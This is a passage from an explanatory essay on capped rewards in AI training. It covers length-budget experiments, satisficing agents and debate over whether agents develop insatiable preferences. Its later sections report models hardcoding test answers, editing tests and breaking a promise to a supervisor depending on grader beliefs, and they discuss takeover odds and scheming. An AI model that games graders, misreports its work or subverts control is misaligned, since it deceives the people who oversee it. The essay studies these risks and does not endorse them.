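| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | 16,000 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | 16,000 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | 16,000 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | 16,000 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

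The models stayed close to a limit that no longer applied. The effect also reached subjects they hadn't trained on. After training with the larger cap, Qwen's average output length fell from 11,150 to 4,560 tokens on science questions and from 38,320 to 8,310 on coding problems.

Before training, Qwen hit a cap of 4,000 tokens on all the competition problems and a cap of 8,000 on 95 percent of them. Excess must therefore have reduced the models' reward very often from the start, which made the conditions about as favorable as they could be.

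Zavidnyi and colleagues also varied what happens when an answer reaches the cap. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on the competition problems after training with a cap of 8,000.

| Treatment of an answer that reaches the cap | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Scores zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Extra penalty for coming close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
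| Training ignores it | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| The model may still give a short answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |

When an overlong answer could still earn its reward, the model could still benefit from a longer length allowance, and there is little sign that it learned a limit. This is expected if a model learns a limit only when exceeding it reduces the reward. But the model also did not improve within the cap, so this training may have changed it very little.

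More surprisingly, the model lost almost as much of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens when training ignored overlong answers instead of penalizing them. Rewarding only the answers that fit under the cap seems to have been enough to cause this loss. An apple gatherer under a flat cap is different, because a trip that ends with twelve apples earns full reward and training reinforces it.

Imitation gave similar results when Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen on its own correct answers. Training on answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens did not teach it a limit, and its accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose by 4.3 points. Training on longer answers that the researchers had cut off at 4,000 tokens and followed with a correct final answer lowered that accuracy by 38.4 points. Examples of finishing early may therefore not be enough to teach an agent to stop early when a task would take longer.

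The models probably didn't learn a rule like "stop at 4,000 tokens", though the tests can't distinguish an internal count from a general shift towards shorter reasoning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made the trained model continue by removing its answer and adding "Wait", it used about 2,600 more tokens but did no better on the competition problems. Besides stopping early, the model had apparently lost some of its ability to use long reasoning.

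That loss is the main drawback. With 64,000 tokens available, the Qwen model trained with the smaller cap was 30.2 percentage points less accurate than before training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found a less obvious drawback. On familiar kinds of problems, training budgets above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept rising with the budget. A limit chosen by looking only at familiar problems would therefore have been too low.

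### Targets in the instructions

Training with a fixed cap teaches an agent the same limit for every task. Designers may prefer an agent that takes its limit from the instructions, but instructing a model to follow a limit works poorly if it hasn't been trained to do so. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when told to use 256, and 735 when told to use 1,024. The length of its reasoning seems to have depended on the problem rather than the requested length.

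Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow such requests. Each math problem came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for an answer of length n was

1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |target − n|

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore earns 0.7. After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps to treat the number as a maximum, with the reward

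clip(α × (target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1) if correct, otherwise 0

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the target is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the following.

| Length | Exact target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the reward for the maximum, a response well under the token limit earns more than one that just meets it, so the reward favors saving tokens even when the response is far from the limit.

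On math problems, the average length of the exact model's answers was within about 3 percent of the target. Individual answers varied more, with a root-mean-square error of 18 percent. The average error grew to 21 percent on science and law-school questions and 41 percent on general knowledge. Another 500 steps of math training reduced these errors to 11 and 24 percent.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all within the trained range. The model could still control length on new subjects, though less precisely. The results don't show what it would do if asked for 50 tokens or 20,000, the equivalent of an orchard with a far lower or higher limit than any in training.

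The exact model's behavior is mild evidence for the objection about certainty. It used the requested number of tokens even on problems that needed fewer, and words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token answers as in its 512-token answers. The extra training that made its lengths more precise also slightly lowered its accuracy at high budgets. So an exact target can lead a model to fill a quota and to give up some quality for precision. But the model filled its quota because it was rewarded for doing so, and nothing suggests that it sought certainty about its own count.

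Developers have since adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial reasoning model trained with both of these rewards, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) combined a length-aware reward with special tokens, inserted while the model writes, that show how much of the budget is left. Its answers stayed closer to the budget than those of earlier methods and were 4.9 percent more accurate on average.

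### Agents told what return to aim for

Some game-playing agents also take a target as an input. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a network that learns from recorded episodes, in which every move comes with the total reward that followed it. Its user then asks for a certain return. After each move, the software subtracts the reward received so far:

remaining target = requested return − rewards so far

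If the request is five apples and the agent has three, it imitates recorded agents that went on to collect two more. Once it has five, the remaining target is zero, and it should imitate agents that collected nothing further. This works only if the recordings include the full number of apples collected. If the return were capped at five, trips with five apples and trips with twelve would have the same return, and the agent would learn to imitate either.

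In the original experiments, requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, such as Pong. But *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) concluded that the original method can't reliably align the two, and introduced a version trained to reduce the gap. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) compared several variants and found that the requested return only marginally influenced what the agents did.

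*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains two further weaknesses. Training doesn't constrain how an agent responds to a request for a return far above any in its recordings. When luck plays a part, a request for a high return also favors actions that sometimes yield a lot, even if they yield little on average. Suppose the recorded agents faced the earlier choice between six certain apples and the rotten tree. Every recorded agent that got twenty apples went to the rotten tree, so an agent asked for twenty goes there too and gets ten on average.

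### Learning to aim for a set amount

An agent can learn to aim for a set amount by trial and error instead of from recordings. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) adapts a standard method called Q-learning for this purpose. If G is the return and ℵ (read "aleph") is the desired amount, three kinds of agent differ as follows.

| Agent | Goal | In the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | make the expected G as large as possible | as many apples as possible |
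| Satisficer | expected G ≥ ℵ | at least five on average |
| Aspiring agent | expected G = ℵ | five on average |

A maximizer that gets at least five apples also counts as a satisficer, so Dumas aimed for the third kind. Dumas wanted to avoid the harm that comes from maximizing an imperfect reward, and cites theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which such maximizing can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

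Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new situation s′, it moves this estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Dumas replaced the maximum with a point between the worst and the best next action:

r + γ × [min Q(s′, a′) + λ × (max Q(s′, a′) − min Q(s′, a′))]

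With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes its return. To act, the agent looks for an action whose estimate equals the desired value. If there is none, it chooses at random between the nearest action above and the nearest below, with probabilities that give the right average. Suppose one tree gives three apples and another gives eight. An agent that aims for five goes to the larger tree with probability

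(5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4

and averages five apples, although it never brings home exactly five.

A fixed λ doesn't reliably produce a particular return. In one small example the expected return is 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gives 5 rather than 10. Dumas therefore also tried giving the agent a target total and updating it along the way. The simple version subtracts each reward from the remaining target. If the target is 10 and the first move happens to bring 15, the remaining target is −5, which the agent may be unable to reach. A more careful version, aspiration rescaling, always sets the new target within the range the agent can still achieve. Dumas proved that its average return matches the original target if the estimates are correct.

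Dumas tested the algorithms on repeated choices between slot machines, a boat race on a small grid and an empty room with a goal square. In practice, simple subtraction was more stable than rescaling, although rescaling caught up in the first two tasks after a million training steps. Neither did well in the empty room. Dumas judged the results promising for the slot machines but concluded that the method isn't yet stable enough to replace maximizing agents.

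An aspiring agent needs more accurate estimates than a maximizer does, which matters for capped objectives in general. A maximizer only has to identify the best action, so it can underestimate every tree by half and still choose the right one. An aspiring agent that wants five apples may go to a tree because it expects three there, and overshoot if the tree holds eight. Estimates in Dumas's experiments often started too low, which led one version of the algorithm to choose maximizing actions early in training.

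### Writing the rule by hand

Heitzig, who supervised Dumas's work, later started a project called SatisfIA, whose members draw a more radical conclusion. In *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, they argue, as a working hypothesis, that the rule by which a very capable AI system chooses its actions "must be hard-coded" rather than emerge from training.

Their main reason is that people could then know the system's basic principles in advance and check them, ideally by proof. They also doubt that anyone could verify whether a trained system follows a complicated objective, even a good one, a concern similar to the one about capped rewards. The project's history also played a part, because it began with reinforcement learning but ran into problems that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with aiming for a set amount.

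The proposed design has two parts. One predicts the consequences of actions and can be a learned model. The other is a fixed algorithm that uses the predictions to choose. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worked out such an algorithm for goals with several quantities. A user could ask for ten apples or oranges in any mixture, at no more than one euro apiece. The algorithm then proceeds roughly like this:

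1. It calculates a range of average outcomes that the agent can still reach from its current situation.
2. It picks a candidate action, with considerable freedom.
3. It adds other candidates that would push the outcome in different directions.
4. It chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals inside the requested set.
5. It adjusts the request to what has happened and repeats the process.

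If the predictions are correct and the request is achievable, the expected totals are guaranteed to be acceptable. Many actions satisfy the request, so designers can use the second step to choose among them for safety, for example by favoring actions that don't put the agent in a position to cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing measures of such risks, because that would bring maximization back in another form.

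This design partly answers the objection about certainty. An agent that needs five apples only on average gains nothing by recounting its basket. But it could meet the same goal by tossing a coin to decide whether to collect no apples or ten. Designers can ask it to prefer less variable outcomes, but the stronger that preference is, the more reason the agent again has to make sure it has five apples.

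The SatisfIA hypothesis explicitly rules out a single large network trained from end to end, which is how developers build today's most capable systems. Whatever rule such a network uses to choose actions emerges from its training. The project's members concede that current systems based on language models don't have the separate parts their design requires. The guarantee also depends on accurate predictions, and Dumas's experiments showed how an agent with poor estimates can overshoot. Dima and colleagues measured how much computation part of their method needs in small random environments, so their experiments don't establish how well the method would restrain an agent in a realistic one.

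In a cruder version of this idea that is already in use, software interrupts a language model after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and makes it answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that this controls length more directly than a request in the prompt, and that several models wrote better code when interrupted at a suitable point, though the best point differed between models and tasks. An interruption can also cut off a useful step. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's trained model was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a similar model limited this way.

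The fixed rule is more dependable, since the model can't exceed it however it reasons. But it only works for quantities that software can count from outside, such as tokens or apples in a basket, and it doesn't change the model's own tendencies. If someone removes the rule, or if the model can get more of something that nobody is counting, nothing it has learned will make it stop.

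## Whether a learned preference for more would be open-ended

An agent that picks up ten keys when it can use three has taken only seven too many, in one maze. To become an open-ended preference for more, this tendency would have to extend to amounts far beyond those in training, carry over to new situations and outweigh the agent's other tendencies. It would also have to guide long plans, such as buying an orchard to get more apples. A small agent in a gridworld can't make such plans, so the case for and against such a preference developing rests mostly on argument rather than experiment.

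### From small tasks to large ones

Developers usually train AI systems on tasks that are smaller and shorter than the ones they eventually care about. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) points out that training therefore doesn't directly select for large-scale goals, so any such goals would have to come from generalization. Ngo considers this likely because it happened to people. Humans evolved in a fairly limited environment, yet some now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world, or care about what happens centuries from now.

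Ngo argues that an agent's goals are made up of concepts, which generalize to new circumstances. For example, an agent that was always rewarded in training for accumulating resources might adopt the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible". An apple gatherer whose reward is capped at five apples meets the "always" condition if it never reaches five in training, but not if it often has a surplus and gets nothing for it.

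A large-scale goal also requires a policy that represents possible outcomes and chooses actions by how much it values them. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) distinguishes these goal-pursuing policies from policies that follow heuristics, which link a situation to an action, such as seeing an apple and grabbing it. A policy that values fuller baskets of apples could work out that buying an orchard would help, even if it had never practiced buying anything. Ngo thought that most policies of the time mainly followed heuristics, and expected goals to become more important as systems learned to act coherently over longer periods. That estimate predates today's language-model agents, but the distinction still applies to them.

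A later version of the paper, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, also appeals to simplicity. For instance, "follow instructions" could be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The paper's main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed instructions in French.

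If all of InstructGPT's training instructions were in English, it could not have learned from them to ignore instructions in French, just as an agent whose training orchards never held more than five apples could not have learned there to leave the surplus. The example therefore supports the worry that a learned preference for more would be open-ended most strongly where surplus is rare in training, which is also where the gridworld agents overshot.

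Human motives are mixed evidence. Ngo and colleagues note that people evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and now often seek it from huge numbers of strangers. But people don't stockpile oxygen. The difference may be that approval was nearly always scarce for our ancestors, while air was nearly always plentiful. That explanation would fit the pattern in the gridworlds, but oxygen is also hard to store, and evolution differs from reinforcement learning in many ways.

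### One insatiable preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page from their online supplement, that adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one makes the whole set insatiable. People stop caring about oxygen once they have enough, for example, but most would keep improving the world for a long time if it were easy. An AI system with many complicated goals would therefore be insatiable if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied.

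A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agent divides its resources between apples, a, and some other thing, w. Each unit of resources buys one unit of either, and the agent's utility is

min(a, 5) + 0.01w

The agent cares a hundred times as much about each of the first five apples as about a unit of w.

| Units of resources | Spent on apples | Spent on w | Share spent on w |
|---|---|---|---|
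| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 999,995 | over 99.999% |

If training never provides more than five units, a weak preference for more has no effect on behavior, and nobody would notice it. With a million units, the same weak preference accounts for almost everything the agent does, as long as nothing else competes for the surplus.

Yudkowsky and Soares add two ways an agent could be insatiable without wanting more of anything. It might never be certain that it has reached its goal and so keep working, like the broomstick that keeps pouring water. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, and spend all available resources on defenses against aliens who could arrive in millions of years. An agent that wants exactly five apples could have either problem, so learning the limit would not be a complete solution.

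The argument holds only if the agent values the extra units more than the effort of getting them. Suppose each unit of w takes effort that the agent values at −0.02. The gain of 0.01 doesn't make up for that effort, so the agent stops after five apples however rich it is. Greater ability can change this. If a better tool brings in ten units for the same effort, the gain is 0.1 and the agent carries on.

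Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about lazy AI systems in *Can we just make it lazy?*. A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might well do so, and they expect the same of a lazy superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. But laziness favors building the servant only if that saves effort overall. If doing the job directly is as easy, a system that just wants the job done would be indifferent between the two options, much as an agent under a flat cap is indifferent to a sixth apple.

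Some drawbacks of taking more grow with the excess, and better tools don't overcome them. If the agent dislikes taking things that people are using, at −0.05 per unit, this outweighs the 0.01 it gains from each extra unit at any scale. An agent can therefore have an insatiable preference for more and still stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would question whether training could produce the right dislike. They compare this to chimpanzees, which many people care about but which are endangered because people also want land and wood.

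### Whether the agent has to be coherent

The calculation assumes that the agent compares everything by a single measure of utility and moves spare resources to wherever they add the most. *AGI safety from first principles* treats this as a matter of degree. It lists six traits of goal-directed agency: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, flexibility, coherence (the whole system works towards the plan it judges best) and scale (sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future). A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. Ngo also argues that intelligence alone won't produce these traits and that training has to select for them.

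The calculation doesn't apply to the learned habits that Turner describes. A habit of grabbing any apple in sight has no limit, but it wouldn't make the agent spend time or money on finding more. The habit doesn't take over because it doesn't control the rest of the agent's behavior.

Animals, including people, seem to be somewhere in between. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* observes that mammals value for their own sake things that were only means to reproduction, and argues that these values change and combine without becoming a single ranking that the animals maximize. On this view, coherent behavior requires only avoiding choices that are worse in every respect, which is a much weaker requirement than spending every spare unit on whatever preference is still unsatisfied.

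Training and commercial pressure could both favor replacing an incoherent agent with a more unified one, because an incoherent agent misses opportunities to get things it values. It is unclear how far these pressures would unify agents. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether the kind of goal-directedness they favor implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that an agent's intelligence alone doesn't show that it has goals.

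Even full coherence wouldn't create an insatiable preference. An agent that cares only about maximizing min(a, 5), where a is its number of apples, is coherent, and it is fully satisfied once it is certain to have five. If an agent already has an insatiable preference, coherence makes that preference determine how it uses spare resources. The argument about sums therefore can't establish the disputed claim that training on a capped reward produces such a preference.

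In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the sum a simplification of their real argument, which is that unrestrained planning has the simpler structure. They imagine a large international effort to train an AI system in environments that penalize doing too much, and predict that it would produce only "a surface patch". The small reasoning models described earlier did learn a length limit from such penalties and carried it over to other subjects. This is evidence against the claim for systems of that size, but their prediction is about a system that becomes superintelligent and modifies itself.

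### When a means crowds out the goal

A misplaced preference can also do harm when resources are scarce. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built an example with three states:

- In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step.
- At the instrumental goal, which is only a means, it loses 1 per step.
- At the terminal goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

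The agent can stay in the common state or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal.

Take M = 20 and ε = 0.02. Leaving the common state takes 50 steps on average, so a full round takes 52. An agent that keeps going round earns

(50 × 0 − 1 + 20) / 52 ≈ 0.37

per step. Now suppose the designers make one mistake and pay M/20, which is 1, for each step at the instrumental goal. A round then earns 21/52 ≈ 0.40 per step under the mistaken reward, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.

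| What the agent does | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward never reaches the terminal goal, and its true reward is the worst possible. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.39, only 2 percent of M, would have this effect. The mistake does no harm if the terminal goal is easy to reach again. With ε = 0.1, a round takes 12 steps and yields 21/12 = 1.75 per step under the mistaken reward, more than the agent could get by staying.

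Designers could make this mistake by learning the reward from people's choices, because people often judge a situation by what it leads to. In the example, being at the instrumental goal is worth about 18.3 more in the long run than being in the common state, and being at the terminal goal about 19.6 more. A reward model that treated these judgments as immediate reward would assign almost as much reward to the means as to the end. Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

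The comparison with capped objectives is fairly close in one respect, since a goal the agent has already met is an extreme case of a goal it can't reach again. After the fifth apple, the agent can earn no more reward, so even a slight fondness for picking would have nothing to compete with.

But Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns an agent that perfectly maximizes a mistaken reward. In the orchard, the reward may be exactly what the designers intended, and the mistake would be in what the policy learned from it. Training on the true reward would also discourage the behavior in their example, because every step at the instrumental goal loses 1 unit of reward, whereas a surplus apple may lose none. And a trained policy need not maximize any internal reward, let alone its average over unlimited time. The example is best read as a warning about how much damage a small misplaced value could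 do in a capable maximizer, not as evidence of how often training would create one.

### Preferences that developers could satisfy

Other unintended preferences might be easy to satisfy. A system might want a grader to give it a high score, for instance, and developers could provide that using almost no resources. Redwood Research's essay on satiating such preferences suggests that developers should often satisfy them, as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously and doing so doesn't make the system much less useful or more ambitious.

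The essay imagines a system called Alex that wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1 percent chance of a reward of 0. The developers promise Alex a reward of 1 for every task in which they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. If that is all Alex wants, it would try to take over only if

chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will pay

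If Alex is 80 percent confident that they will, it needs a chance of success above 79 percent. Without the promise, a far lower chance might be enough, since Alex would have less to lose.

To find out what satisfies a system, the developers could offer it choices between a certain payment and a gamble on something better, and raise the certain payment until the system accepts it. This would also be a direct test for an open-ended preference, because a system that always wants more might never prefer the certain payment. In that case, Redwood Research proposes paying with a lottery. The system's chance of receiving the maximum payment would be

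p = U + (1 − U) × task score

where U is the chance it gets just for cooperating. With U = 0.9 and a task score of 0.5, the chance is 95 percent, and it drops to zero if the developers catch the system trying to subvert their control. The system never becomes satisfied, but it has a lot to lose by misbehaving. The developers still have to pay out the maximum regularly, so it has to be something they can afford.

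The most serious drawback follows from the argument about insatiable preferences. Suppose a system's motivation is 90 percent desire for reward and 10 percent desire for long-term power. Once the developers have satisfied the desire for reward, the system could behave almost as if it wanted only power, though it would still be more careful about getting caught than a system that never cared about reward.

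The proposal also has practical problems. A satisfied system may put in less effort. Further training could restore the effort, but the same offer might then no longer satisfy the system. The proposal would stop working for systems vastly more powerful than people. Developers also need to know what the system wants, and when Redwood asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, which is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a satiable system may still be hard to satisfy, since it might want a whole solar system or see people as a threat to what it already has.

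Whether the proposal works for the apple gatherer depends on what the agent has learned. A few extra apples would satisfy an agent that always takes one or two more than it needs, but not an agent that wants as many as possible. The second kind of agent is the reason to worry about capped rewards.

### A good grade instead of more

A policy trained on a capped reward might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motivations. A fitness-seeker aims for whatever makes training keep its behavior, or for something closely connected to that. The essay discusses three main kinds:

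| Kind of fitness-seeker | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | a high reward for the current episode |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | strong reinforcement of the action it is taking now |
| Deployment influence seeker | influence on how the deployed system behaves, even at the expense of reward |

When a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, every action in that episode has the same return, so a policy of the second kind behaves exactly like one of the first. The two kinds could differ when developers reward individual steps.

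These goals are plausible because each is simple and applies in every training environment. They also need less reasoning than scheming, in which a system seeks reward only to gain power later. A schemer has to keep checking whether seeking reward still serves its plan. If that check never makes a difference in training, the part of the network that does it might gradually disappear, leaving a policy that just seeks reward.

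Fitness-seeking and a learned preference for more are competing explanations of the same evidence. A coding agent might run extra checks because it has learned to do as much as possible or because it wants to be sure of passing. The two need different remedies. Episodes in which a surplus lowers the score would expose a policy that always takes more, but not one that wants a high score and correctly predicts what the grader rewards, because that policy would do well in those episodes too.

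Some misbehavior in current systems already points in this direction. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AI systems routinely hardcode answers to test cases, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. It describes this behavior as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that if flawed training will produce some unintended motivation anyway, developers could steer it towards a harmless kind of reward-seeking.

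### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. This is the Apollo Research and OpenAI study mentioned earlier in connection with varied training.

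The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain Python style and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example. Then both copies wrote code, and the researchers measured

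grader gap = (share using the style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (share using the style when users like it and the grader doesn't)

If the shares are 80 and 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The opposing preference is essential because, in early tests, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that switched styles might therefore have been trying to please its users rather than the grader. The researchers used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They made the grader's preference conflict with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented EU law.

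To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

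They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

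In another test, this one involving honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
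|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Training that rewards cheating had a comparable effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. For one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

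A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes an example that needed no invented documents. A late version of o3 had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 when stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. Even so, the trend is the most direct evidence in this debate that reinforcement learning can shift what a language model pursues. But it concerns a model's attention to its grader, not whether the model wants more of anything.

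### Whether a capped grade would be enough

Suppose a policy wants only a high grade for the current episode, and picking five apples earns the maximum grade of 1. Once it is sure of a 1, it is indifferent to a sixth apple, so a leftover habit of picking could determine whether it picks one. If it is unsure, it may pick spares or keep checking. It might also pick extra apples because it believes graders like thoroughness, even when the actual grader ignores the surplus.

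A policy that learns to pursue perfect grades may not treat grades as capped. If every grade in training stopped at 1, training couldn't distinguish the goal of getting full marks from the goal of getting the highest possible number. Redwood proposes "honest tests", in which developers actually give a system control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. In such a test, a policy whose goal is full marks might enter a 1, while a policy whose goal is the highest number might fill the field with nines.

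Episode length also matters, because a system rewarded after building one piece of software has little time to carry out an ambitious plan to secure that reward. If the system treats its entire deployment as one episode, Redwood Research considers a takeover attempt much more plausible. A deployment influence seeker is more worrying because no grade would satisfy its goal. Training against visible reward-seeking could unintentionally favor such a system, since it would give up reward in order to survive.

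### Adapting the method to a cap

Højmark and colleagues note that their approach could measure tendencies other than reward-seeking, and it would need only modest changes to test how a model responds to a cap. Researchers could train three copies of a model on different documents about a grader, then ask each copy to write at least five test cases for a program, with time and space for many more. The first copy's documents would say that every additional test case raises the grade. The second's would say that five earn full marks and the grader ignores the rest. The third's would say that five earn full marks and each further one lowers the grade. All the documents would say that users want exactly five.

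| What the model pursues | Every case raises the grade | Grade capped at five | Extra cases lower the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good grade and nothing else | many | about five | five |
| As many cases as possible | many | many | many |
| A good grade first, then more if it's free | many | many | five |
| The limit that users want | five | five | five |

The third row is the earlier policy that takes surplus apples only when there is no penalty. An ordinary capped reward can never reveal this policy, but the difference between the last two columns here would.

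The researchers would have to run the test before and after training the model on a capped reward to learn whether that training affected what the model pursues. They could also increase the room for test cases from ten to a thousand. If the excess stays at two or three, the model has probably learned a routine. If it grows with the available room, an open-ended preference becomes more likely. To distinguish a preference for more from caution, they could tell the model that the grader has already recorded full marks.

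This design offers less protection than the original because the users' wish is the same for every copy, so it no longer always opposes the grader's. A model that learns about a capped grade might conclude that moderation is good in general. Something similar may have happened in the promise test, where both copies of the early o3 broke their promises less often than before they read the documents, probably because so much of the text was about honesty. Comparing the copies would help, since all of them would have read about the number five.

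If each of the three copies wrote five test cases, the model might have learned the limit or forgotten what it read about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about the documents but still fail to use the information in a task. Researchers would therefore have to look for signs that the model recalled the grader while writing the tests.
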